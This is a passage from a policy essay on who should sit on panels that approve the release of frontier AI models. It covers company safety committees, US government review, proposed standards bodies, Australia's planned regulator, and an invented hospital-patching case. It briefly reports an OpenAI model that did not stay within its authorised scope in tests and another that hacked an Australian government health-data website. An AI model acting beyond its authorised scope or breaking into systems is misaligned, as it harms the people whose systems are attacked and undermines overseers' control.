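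Formal power may also be hard to use. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned within four days, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about AI safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a committee blocked a dangerous model. But it does show that employees and investors can defeat a board acting within its legal authority. Members of a safety committee would presumably consider this before halting a release worth billions.

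Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on internal councils to decide on releases. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches one of the company's critical capability levels can go on general release only after the appropriate governance body inside Google has accepted the written case that it is safe. A group decides instead of one executive, so one person's misjudgment is less likely to determine the outcome. But the panel is still narrow, because all its members work for the same company.

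None of the three companies gives lay citizens a vote on releases or reserves seats for people who would be harmed, such as staff at a hospital that someone might attack with a model's help.

### Two models that stayed off the market

Under these arrangements, companies do sometimes withhold a model. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave selected organisations access so they could find and repair the flaws in their own systems first. Under the policy then in force, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer could decide this without approval from the board or the trust.

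In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Altman may have made this decision on the recommendation of the Safety Advisory Group, or the Safety and Security Committee may have forced it on him. Outsiders would see the same outcome in either case, so it doesn't show how much power the committee has.

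Both decisions count against the simplest argument for a broader panel, that developers will always release whatever they have built. Each company gave up sales during fierce competition. But a company has its own reasons to hold back a model that might break into its customers' computers or ignore their instructions, since it would face lawsuits and lose business. In these two cases, the companies' interests matched the public's. A harder test would be a very profitable model that mainly harmed people who were not customers.

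Specialists were best placed to answer the technical question about Mythos Preview. Choosing who should have early access was a different matter. A large software company can protect millions of users by repairing its products first, which is a strong reason to start with such companies. But the people who run small hospitals and waterworks, which can be slow to install repairs, would want to know how long limited access would last, and Anthropic's procedure reserves no seat for them.

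### The US government's review

The US government began to take a larger part in these decisions in the summer of 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order asks companies to let the government examine certain models for 30 days before they go to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Taking part is voluntary. The order leaves the definition of covered models to a classified process for measuring their ability to attack and defend computer networks.

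The National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, leads this work. The other participants are the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Department of Defense. These are good specialists to assess a model that can break into computers. But a model might also help somebody make a pathogen, and the order assigns no tasks to any health agency. It gives no role to the virologists and epidemiologists who dominated the bird flu meetings.

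That same month, the government also acted outside the voluntary process by making Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, because of security fears. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that officials used an export control order, and that Anthropic's most advanced models were unavailable for 19 days. Universities, health systems and banks that had built services on them had no warning. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request, and wider release took two weeks. When De Mooy wrote in August, about 100 organisations were on the approved list, and nobody had published the criteria for joining it.

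De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable, but objects that a developer can't find out what will trigger a review, how long it can last, or how to appeal against the result. The White House had said it would keep the whole framework secret. She contrasts this with export controls on computer hardware, where the government has for decades published the performance levels at which a licence is required while keeping its methods of assessment classified. She also wants the model to be released automatically if the review runs out of time, unless officials can name a legal power to withhold it and give their reasons.

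Her comparison counters the usual argument for secrecy. Reviewers need to hide the details of a successful attack, but not how many models they examined, how long they took, or what level of ability leads to a refusal. Without those facts, even Congress could not tell whether the reviewers were being careful or arbitrary.

In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a former White House staff member wrote that nobody he knew in the administration had any experience with frontier AI. The government had hired someone who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models, but senior officials dismissed him within days. The centre's staff reportedly spent much of the crisis under an order to stop work. Because the reviewers had no standard for what would make a model safe enough, the essayist expected them to refuse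 every request for a general release.

The essay carries a notice that it does not represent the views of OpenAI, which had a model under restriction, so the author may not be a neutral judge. His prediction was also too strong, because OpenAI was allowed to widen access to GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's models became available again. But his complaint about expertise does not depend on his sympathies, and supporters of broader panels should take it seriously. Officials are outsiders to the companies, and many of those reviewing models were apparently nonexperts too. They could refuse a release but lacked specialists to advise them on when to do so.

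He also argues that if officials allow only 100 companies to use the best models, those companies will mostly be ones that already have money and influence, which he regards as incompatible with a democratic republic. He thinks developers learn to build better safeguards by watching large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do while access is restricted. His objection to concentrated access is a value judgment that a panel of security specialists has no special authority to make. His point about safeguards is a technical claim, and it applies poorly to published weights, which a developer cannot recall.

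### What a second reviewer adds

Whether a government review improves on the company's own depends on how good the reviewers are and where they get their evidence. To use hypothetical figures, suppose a company wrongly passes 20% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that a second reviewer has the same error rates and that a model needs approval from both.

| Second reviewer | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
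|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% |
| Equally skilled, with independent evidence | 4% | 19% |
| Equally skilled, but adopts the company's conclusion half the time | 12% | 14.5% |
| Unskilled, and approves half of all models at random | 10% | 55% |

The skilled and independent reviewer cuts the share of dangerous models that get through from 20% to 4%, because both reviewers would have to miss the same model. If the reviewer adopts the company's conclusion in half of all cases, much of that improvement disappears. An unskilled reviewer still stops some dangerous models, but only by blocking more than half of the safe ones, which is roughly what Hyperdimensional warned about. Reviewers who understood the models but relied on the company for all their test results would look more professional but could let more dangerous models through.

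De Mooy's worry about secrecy matters here too, because outsiders cannot tell which row of the table applies if the reviewers never publish their results.

### Proposals for a standards body

Several people in the industry have proposed a permanent body to do this work. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants one modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he proposes a board that would include leading independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Industry would probably provide most of the money. At first, companies would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell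 it in the United States.

The open-source seats are a useful addition. Developers who publish weights have different interests from companies that sell access, and they would notice if a test made sense only for a model behind an interface. They would also see the benefits differently. But they are still AI developers who want to release models.

Hassabis writes at the end of his essay that questions about economics, values and human purpose "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but he does not give the rest of society a place on the board that would decide whether a model passes. He seems to regard a release test as technical and to leave the social questions for later. Harry Collins and Robert Evans drew a similar line between a technical phase and a political one. However, the pass mark for a release test is a risk threshold, and the board could ask nonexperts to help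 set it before the technical staff begin testing.

FINRA would be a partial precedent for this, since its rules require more public members than industry members on its board. "Public" here means independent of the brokerage business, so these members are often experienced professionals, but the principle that the regulated industry should not hold most seats would transfer easily to AI.

Dario Amodei has argued for a federal agency. Its officials could have legal power to refuse a release and, unlike the board of a private body, would answer to elected politicians. The agency would still need to hire people who understand the models, and the treatment of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation suggests this could be difficult. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy similarly recommends that third parties decide which developers have to show that their models are safe and whether their arguments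 are good enough. It recommends doing this through national regulation or, in the shorter run, through voluntary arrangements with auditors and standards organisations.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Mowshowitz reads the company's share filing to mean that Anthropic accepts these evaluators but makes any slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry. An evaluator who is present during development can question the tests while there is still time to change them, as Heather Douglas would want. But unless the evaluator also has a vote, the chief executive can hear the evaluator's concerns and still release the model.

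### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The proposal closest to becoming real in late 2026 came from the companies themselves. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies hoped to launch it, without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

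Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted a body under federal supervision. Stan (2026) explains in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan failed when a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration. The authority would still be modeled on FINRA, but without the supervision that gives FINRA's decisions their force. Nobody had said what it could do to a company that ignored its standards.

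*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest list of possible leaders. The working group was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, but it had not yet approached some of them, and others may no longer have been under consideration.

| Person | Background | Role under discussion |
|---|---|---|
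| Sriram Krishnan | Former AI policy adviser to President Trump | Leadership |
| Arati Prabhakar | Head of the White House science office under President Biden | Leadership |
| Condoleezza Rice | Former US secretary of state | Leadership |
| David Friedberg | Entrepreneur and investor | Leadership |
| Beth Barnes | Founder and head of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models | Scientific adviser |
| Paul Christiano | AI safety researcher | Scientific adviser |

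The list is more varied than the leadership of any AI company's safety group. It includes people who have served presidents of both parties, and Rice would bring experience of international crises that few AI researchers have. The organisers seem to want political figures to lead and technical specialists to advise, a reasonable division of work if the leaders ask good questions. But all six are prominent Americans from government, technology or finance. A model released in the United States can be used for an attack in Kenya, and nobody on the list was there to represent people outside the country, or workers, patients or consumers within it.

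Christiano's roles illustrate how few specialists there are. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If he also advised the authority, he would have a part in OpenAI's own oversight, the government's testing and the industry's standards. Even if he gave excellent advice in all three roles, three reviews that depend on one person's judgment are worth less than three separate ones. He could also end up advising on standards that OpenAI would have to meet.

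The authority's membership also affects who has to follow its rules. Under current plans, it would support third-party tests before release, set rules for reporting accidents, certify auditors and write the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to be part of the first round, though their models could come under the standards later. Some people in the industry feared that the three founders would use the standards to keep out competitors. The fear is plausible, since a large company can afford a test that would ruin a small one. The open-source seats in Hassabis's proposal could help prevent this.

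The working group had not decided whether the authority should run its own tests. Some members doubted that the government's centre had the resources to examine increasingly complicated models. If the authority does test, companies with a financial interest in the results will be paying the testers. Anthropic's policy includes protections against reviewers who depend on a developer for their income, and these would be worth copying.

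### The White House accord and Australia's regulator

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed what the White House called an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it.

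A board committee could refuse a release if the company gave it that power, as OpenAI did with its Safety and Security Committee. An auditor normally has a more limited job. Anthropic's policy already provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures, and states that the reviewer will not judge the results. Such an auditor could report that two executives had read and signed the risk report without judging whether they were right. The accord therefore adds people who can check the process, but leaves the companies to decide how much risk to take.

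Australia plans to use the law instead. On November 10 its government announced that it would require safety and security measures from any frontier AI company operating in the country, and create a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) links the decision to the discovery that an OpenAI model had hacked a government website, a portal for data on the public health insurance scheme. The hack happened in June, and the government did not hear of it until September.

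Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes announced duties that would require companies to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, report incidents quickly and publish their safety frameworks. The law firm notes that there was not yet a draft law, a start date or a threshold for which companies would be covered. None of the duties requires a company to ask permission before a release, so the regulator might be able to punish a reckless decision but not prevent it. The threat of a penalty could still make a company more careful, especially if it knew independent evaluators would see the model.

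Australia's AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the evaluations. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, wanted the government to set minimum requirements for the people who do this testing. "Where are those people in the plan?" its chief executive asked in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The society has an interest in jobs for its members, but the American experience suggests the question is a good one. The announcement didn't mention nonexperts either. Since the government still has to consult the public and write the law, Australia has more freedom than the other places described here to decide who sits on the regulator's board, if there is one.

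The table lists who has a seat in each arrangement as it stood in November 2026, or as its supporters had described it by then. "Empty" means no rule or announced plan reserves a seat for that kind of member.

| Arrangement | Seats filled | Who can refuse a release | Seats empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company experts and executives, directors, trustees from policy and global health | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust when marginal risk is central | Lay citizens, groups likely to bear the harm |
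| OpenAI | Company experts, the chief executive, foundation directors | The chief executive, and the Safety and Security Committee | Lay citizens, groups likely to bear the harm |
| Google DeepMind | Company experts and managers | Internal councils | Anyone from outside the company |
| Executive Order 14409 | Security, defence and science officials | Nobody under the voluntary process, though officials have used export controls | Health agencies, independent researchers, lay citizens |
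| Hassabis's standards body (proposed) | Independent technical experts, open-source developers | Nobody at first, later the body itself | Lay citizens, groups likely to bear the harm |
| Amodei's federal agency (proposed) | Government officials | The agency, if Congress gave it the power | Depends on the law that creates it |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Former officials, an investor and AI safety specialists, if the reported candidates accept | Not settled | People from other countries, consumers, workers, lay citizens |
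| White House accord (signed, voluntary) | Directors and an outside auditor | The companies | Lay citizens, groups likely to bear the harm |
| Australia's regulator (announced) | Officials, with technical staff from the AI Safety Institute | Not settled, though the regulator could impose penalties | Not settled |

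## Which members a release panel needs and what each contributes

The leading AI companies don't include lay citizens or the people a bad release would hurt on their release panels. Adding them helps only if each has a job that nobody else on the panel can do, and the published designs for AI panels differ on what those jobs are.

### Three published designs

Liang and colleagues want a review board that understands both AI models and the effects of technology on society, with members from universities, industry and civil society and from different demographic groups. They think the public would not trust a board full of developers, but that a board without any might achieve little and lose touch with reality. However, the board would advise developers only on research access, not on releases to the public.

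Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a much narrower board. She imagines that the US government has taken over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. A civilian-led board of technical experts would have the legal power to forbid the project from training a larger model or using one internally. One of her precedents is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, all experts in nuclear safety. She warns against choosing members by their publications in machine learning, because a survey of 111 AI experts found that most had never heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

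She wants the board to judge only technical safety, partly to keep it from gaining too much power. But she also asks it to set acceptable risk thresholds, on which technical experts have no special authority. She admits that technical safety is hard to separate from strategy, since a board worried about falling behind a rival country might tolerate more risk.

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) lists options for AI companies instead of a single design. Most existing boards have 10 to 20 members, though Google's had eight and Meta's had 22. Schuett and colleagues expect most boards to need technical, ethical and legal expertise, and they want members of different races, genders and regions, including people from historically marginalised communities.

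Two company boards failed for different reasons. Google chose some members whom its own employees would not accept, and it closed its board after protests, a week after announcing it. Nine of the eleven members of a board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned because the company announced plans for taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them first. Better appointments would not have prevented the resignations at Axon.

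The designs differ because the boards would do different work. A board that develops shared norms for research access needs members from many institutions, or the institutions will ignore the norms. A board that can stop a training run needs people who can tell whether the run is dangerous. A panel that decides on public release has to judge the danger and whether the public should accept it, so it needs specialists as good as Hastings-Woodhouse's and a range of members closer to Liang's.

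### The people who built and tested the model

The developer's engineers can explain what the model does, how they trained it and why it behaved oddly in a test. Nobody outside the company knows as much, so the panel needs one of these engineers. But they may own shares in the company and have spent months trying to make the model succeed. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold or distort information, intentionally or not, and can hide important facts in long documents.

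*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes a body of five to seven people, with no seat for any laboratory it judges. It would assess what companies say about who can stop a model, which takes less technical knowledge than assessing the model itself. On a release panel, an engineer should have a seat but no vote, and should leave before the others decide.

Independent evaluators check whether the developer's claims are true. They know how to test for dangerous abilities and how a model might conceal them. Their typical mistake is to treat a test score as a measure of danger, when danger also depends on who would use the model and against whom.

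Evaluators may also be less independent than they appear. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the people who can do this work have often worked for an AI company or will do so later. Ahmed (2026) alleges in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN's scientific panel on AI has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assessed. The allegation comes from a small outlet's own investigation, but any panel could face a similar one. Evaluators should vote, but only after disclosing who pays for their work.

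### The people who know the attack and the repair

A specialist in the harm a model could cause can explain how someone would use the model in an attack, how much skill that would take and how much damage it would do. The panel needs a virologist or an epidemiologist for a model that helps design pathogens, and a penetration tester for one that finds software flaws.

These specialists may exaggerate a danger by imagining what they could do with the model, or underrate it because they forget how hard beginners find the steps that specialists find easy. They can also have a stake in the answer. A security consultant sells protection, and the flu researchers who briefed the US biosecurity board had reason to fear restrictions on their work. Specialists should still vote, because the panel relies on them for much of its estimate of how likely harm is.

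People who defend against attacks know different things from people who carry them out. A professional hacker can say how quickly a criminal could use a flaw, while the person who runs a hospital's computers can say how long the hospital would take to fix it. In ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery*, security manager Daniel Bechenea observes that customers don't install fixes any faster when software makers produce them faster.

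Hospitals have asked for this seat. In *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos* (Becker's Hospital Review), Sha Edathumparampil, who runs information technology at Baptist Health South Florida, complains that health care seemed to be missing from the organisations with early access to Claude Mythos Preview. He says hospitals can't switch off clinical systems whenever they like, and their thin margins make advanced security tools hard to afford. Rosenbacke and colleagues also reserve a seat for an industry that uses AI.

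Defenders may favour delay too readily, because a release means more work for them and much of the benefit goes to others. They also tend to know only their own organisation. Jefferson Health in Philadelphia, for example, told Becker's that it was preparing to install repairs the same day, which many hospitals could not do. Defenders should still vote, because the harm depends on repairs as much as on attacks.

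Security officials know who is already trying to carry out such attacks and whether a hostile government has a similar model, so they can tell the panel whether delaying the release would achieve anything. But the other members can't check secret evidence, and an agency that spies on foreign networks may benefit from unrepaired flaws.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest that a small group with security clearance should help improve the tests, but that the government should not write them. They also want disclosure levels fixed from the start, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has defined the limits. Nguyen has an insider's perspective as a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. An official on the panel should advise but not vote, since the government already has its own powers to intervene.

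### Lawyers, economists and ethicists

A lawyer tells the panel what it may require and who would be liable if the release went wrong. Both vary by country. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patch Responsibility Remains Up for Grabs as AI Unearths Decades of Flaws*, the European Union puts more of the duty to fix software on its makers, while the United States leaves more of it to users. India expects organisations to repair internet-facing flaws within 12 hours if attackers are already using them. Lawyers typically err by treating a lawful release as an acceptable one, or by worrying more about lawsuits than about injuries that would never reach a court. The lawyer should advise without voting, as legal advisers do in many tribunals.

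An economist or another social scientist asks who gains, who loses and how people will change their behaviour. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found such a change after Project Glasswing gave selected US companies early access to the model Mythos Preview. Software makers pay outside researchers to find flaws, and those researchers had no access to the model. After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the selected companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

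No test of the model could have revealed that effect, because it came from people looking for work where they had less competition. But economists can neglect what they can't count, and Mosk had no data on whether anyone installed the repairs. An economist should vote, because the panel has to compare gains and losses that fall on different people.

An ethicist examines the panel's reasons. If the members want to release a model because a rival will soon release a similar one, an ethicist can ask whether they would accept that excuse from the rival. Ethicists can also separate questions that other members treat as one, such as whether a release does more good than harm and whether it treats the people it harms fairly. An ethicist may be too attached to one moral theory, and a company may appoint one mainly to look responsible. An ethicist should advise without voting.

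### The people outside the industry

Representatives of an affected group can say what the harm would be like and which part of it would be worst. Patients, for example, could tell a panel whether they would rather have their records stolen or their operations cancelled. The Federation of American Scientists similarly argues that people affected by AI systems that decide on jobs or loans should help choose which measures of fairness to use, because no system can satisfy all of them at once.

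People who would suffer losses from a release have a strong claim to a vote, even though their representative may speak only for the organised part of the group or for whoever funds its organisation.

Randomly chosen citizens can say how much risk they would accept for the benefits, and they have no career or campaign to protect. Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance*, by a former Meta employee, would have the public define the values and experts work within them. However, citizens may side with the most fluent specialist, and they learn most of what they know about the model from the panel's own briefings. They should have a vote, and the panel should include at least two of them, because the experience of ethics boards suggests that a single outsider often feels outranked.

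Members from other countries can describe people and systems that a national panel would overlook. In October 2026, Google said its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in hospital software used around the world (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). If an American panel decided who should learn of such a flaw first, its decision would affect patients in many countries.

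A foreign member may follow instructions from home, though. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the same tension on the UN panel between governments, which want assessments that take account of politics, and scientists, who need freedom from political influence. For the European Union's scientific panel on AI, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on Scientific Panel of Experts* recommends at least one national from each member country, which would leave 29 places for other qualified people, including some from outside Europe. A release panel could not be that large. A foreign member should have a vote only if they sit as an individual rather than for a government.

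The chair makes sure the panel has a clear question and that everyone with something to add has spoken. This takes experience running hearings more than knowledge of AI, so a retired judge might do it well. A chair can narrow the discussion too much, as the chairs at Asilomar did when they ruled questions of public policy out of order. The chair should vote only to break a tie, which makes it easier to treat all sides alike.

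### An invented case: a model that finds flaws faster than anyone can repair them

The company, the model and the figures in this case are invented. The model finds 300 serious flaws a month in widely used software, but the software makers can repair only 100 a month. After three months, 600 of the 900 reported flaws would still be unrepaired. The company proposes to give the makers early access for 90 days, so they can repair the worst flaws, and then to sell access to everyone.

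Whether real models find flaws faster than people can repair them depends on the software. Mosk found that the large companies in Project Glasswing more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese companies without access, and still repaired them as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds.

Maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, had more trouble. According to a study by the security vendor Tuskira, described in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026), Mythos Preview found about 25 verified flaws a day in such software, while maintainers visibly repaired about 1.5. Some maintainers publish repairs without announcing them, so the true repair rate may be higher. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's ability to find flaws, found that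 maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws reported to them in bulk, and that the share was already low before such models existed. Among the better-organised reports it sampled, the median time from report to repair was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026.

Suppose seven specialists in AI and computer security review the invented company's plan. They can establish that the flaws are real, that the model is much better than the tools already on sale, and that its safeguards stop most customers from using it to attack others. They estimate that the makers will have fixed the most dangerous flaws by day 60. That leaves a margin of 30 days, so they approve the plan.

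The specialists' work is careful, and no group of citizens could have done it. But a patch protects only those who have installed it, and Alspach (2026) notes in *Six Months After Mythos, Here’s How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* that many companies can take weeks or months to install one. The table lists some of what the specialists didn't know.

| Missing information in the invented case | Who could supply it |
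|---|---|
| Hospitals need 120 days to install a repair, and one in ten has devices that nobody can repair | Someone who runs a hospital's computers |
| A foreign rival will probably sell an equally capable model from day 120 | A security official |
| The makers' contracts leave hospitals to pay for the damage from an attack | A lawyer |
| Protecting the devices that nobody can repair would cost $50,000 per hospital, and the hospitals with the oldest devices have the least money | An economist |
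| Patients fear a closed emergency department more than stolen records | A patients' representative |
| Some of the hospitals are in countries where the makers have no technical staff | A member from another country |

Suppose 2,000 hospitals use the software. They would finish installing the repairs on day 180, so selling access on day 90 would leave them unprotected for 90 days. If each hospital has a 1% chance of a serious attack in that time, attackers would hit about 20 of them.

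The rival's model would be on sale from day 120. If attackers could use it just as easily, waiting until day 180 would spare only about seven hospitals, and attackers would still hit about 13.

The hospital's representative might suggest a better plan, in which makers repair hospital software first. If the makers published the repairs on day 15 instead of day 60, hospitals would finish installing them on day 135. With general access from day 120, hospitals would be unprotected for 15 days, and attackers would hit about three of them. The danger could begin earlier, because a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Software vendors told Bayer's head of information security that attackers now need less than seven hours to use that information, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

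None of these dates would help the 200 hospitals with devices that nobody can repair. Real hospitals have this problem too, and *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it* (Zorz, 2026) gives the usual advice in its title. Following it would cost $10 million in the invented case. The economist would point out that the company earns the money from the release while the poorest hospitals pay to make it safe, and the lawyer could say whether the panel has the power to make the company pay instead. The citizens and the patients' representative would still have to judge whether to accept three attacks in exchange for a tool that lets every small business check its own software.

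The specialists could have learned most of this by calling witnesses, if they had thought of it. In the real case, none of the twelve organisations that Anthropic named as launch partners for Project Glasswing was a hospital or a maker of medical devices, though Anthropic also gave access to organisations it didn't name, and some of those may have been hospitals. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the problem as a queue in which an organisation becomes less safe when findings arrive faster than it can handle them. To apply that model to a hospital, the modeller needs someone to tell them how fast the hospital can handle findings.

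### A panel of seven and a panel of thirteen

A panel can hear from some of these people as witnesses instead of giving them seats. It needs about seven members to cover the main questions. A panel of thirteen can include every kind of member and a second citizen.

| Member | Panel of seven | Panel of thirteen | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineer | Witness | 1 | No |
| Independent evaluator | 1 | 1 | Yes |
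| Specialist in the harm | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Defender | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Security official | Witness | 1 | No |
| Lawyer | Witness | 1 | No |
| Economist or social scientist | Witness | 1 | Yes |
| Ethicist | None | 1 | No |
| Representative of an affected group | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Citizen chosen at random | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Member from another country | None | 1 | Yes |
| Chair | 1 | 1 | Only to break a tie |

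The smaller panel has six ordinary votes, three for specialists and three for nonexperts, so neither group can approve a release alone. The larger panel has eight. If the economist has studied the harm in question, specialists hold four of them, so it would be sensible to choose a nonexpert as the member from another country, which would give nonexperts four as well.

In the invented case, the panel of seven would find out how long hospitals take and what patients fear most. It would learn about the rival's model only if it called a security official, and it would probably never hear about the hospitals abroad. The panel of thirteen would have all this information from the first meeting, when someone could still change the plan.

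The larger panel has drawbacks too. In a two-hour discussion, seven members could each speak for about 17 minutes, but thirteen could each speak for only about nine. A panel of thirteen also takes longer to recruit, brief and bring together. But Schuett and colleagues note that one member's conflict of interest matters more on a small board. A member with a hidden interest would control one vote in six on the smaller panel and one in eight on the larger.

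The choice could depend on whether the developer can reverse the release. Seven people could reasonably approve access for selected testers, because the developer can end that access if they turn out to be wrong. Publishing a model's weights is permanent, which justifies the extra time thirteen people need. Hastings-Woodhouse applies the same principle to voting, with a simple majority for decisions the project can reverse and a larger majority for those it may be unable to reverse.

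### Objections to the wider membership

Two citizens cannot represent the public, as critics of the citizens' seats point out. If 30% of the public would refuse a certain risk however large the benefit, two randomly chosen citizens would have a 49% chance of including nobody with that view. With twelve citizens, the chance would be about 1%. Two citizens can ask what an ordinary person would ask and object when the specialists take something for granted, but nobody should present their votes as public consent. A larger assembly could set the risk threshold in advance, and the panel's two citizens could then check that the specialists were applying it honestly.

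Ethicists raise a different problem because they are experts too. They have usually studied at universities and write for one another, and they may be as far removed from a hospital porter as any engineer is. Their training helps them find bad arguments but doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should accept, so the ethicist in the table has no vote. Specialists' votes also express their values, but the panel needs their judgment about uncertain facts as well. The ethicist's job is to explain clearly why an argument is weak, and the other members can then decide what to do about it.

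The last objection is that large panels decide badly. Schuett and colleagues agree that smaller groups find discussion and consensus easier. Most company boards have 10 to 20 members, but that does not show that this is a good size. One solution is to divide the work. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommends a council of 40 countries and a separate committee of 15 to 20 technical experts, so that the experts can settle scientific questions apart from the diplomats.

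A release panel of thirteen could do the same on a smaller scale. The evaluator, the specialist in the harm and the defender would work with the developer's engineer to estimate the probability of harm, and the whole panel would meet to set the conditions and decide on release. At least one of the citizens should sit with the technical group from the start, while there is still time to question its choices. In the invented case, that citizen might have asked what happens after day 60, when the repairs exist but nobody has installed them.

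## How members are chosen, informed and allowed to decide

A panel with the right thirteen members can still be useless if the company can dismiss them or decide what they see, or if nobody has to consider their decision. Problems can also start earlier, when the members are chosen.

### Who appoints, pays and removes the members

Google chose the eight members of its AI ethics council itself and announced them on March 26, 2019. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition against her because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, said he would not serve. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had met.

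James may have been a bad choice, but a council without any conservatives would have had trouble claiming to reflect American opinion. Google could have defended the appointment more easily if it had first explained what the seat was for and asked somebody outside the company to fill it. Because it did neither, employees could read each appointment as an endorsement by their employer. The council also had no protection, because Google could close it at any time.

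A charter and decades of history did not protect the members of the US vaccine committee from dismissal. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive which vaccines. Its advice has unusual force because US law links insurance coverage and a federal programme of free childhood vaccines to it. On June 9, 2025, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members. He said the committee had lost the public's trust because of conflicts of interest, although members already had to declare their interests and abstain when they had a conflict. He also complained that without the dismissals, the administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. Staggered terms are meant to cause that delay, but they can't if one official may remove every member at once.

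Kennedy named eight replacements two days later and added more that autumn. They came from varied occupations and included a professor of operations management, a psychiatrist and an emergency doctor, but several had publicly criticised COVID-19 vaccines. In December the new committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby, and to let parents and doctors decide if the mother tested negative for the virus. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommends for all children from 17 to 11, without a committee vote. The American Academy of Pediatrics kept publishing its own schedule, and groups of states began to issue their own advice. In March a federal judge in Massachusetts suspended most of the new appointments and the new committee's votes. He found that the government had probably broken the law on advisory committees, which requires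 a fair balance of viewpoints.

Kennedy, whose opinions were well known, chose all the replacements. A defender could say that he broadened a narrow panel, but if an appointer picks people from ten professions because they agree with him, their errors may be as closely correlated as those of ten people from one laboratory.

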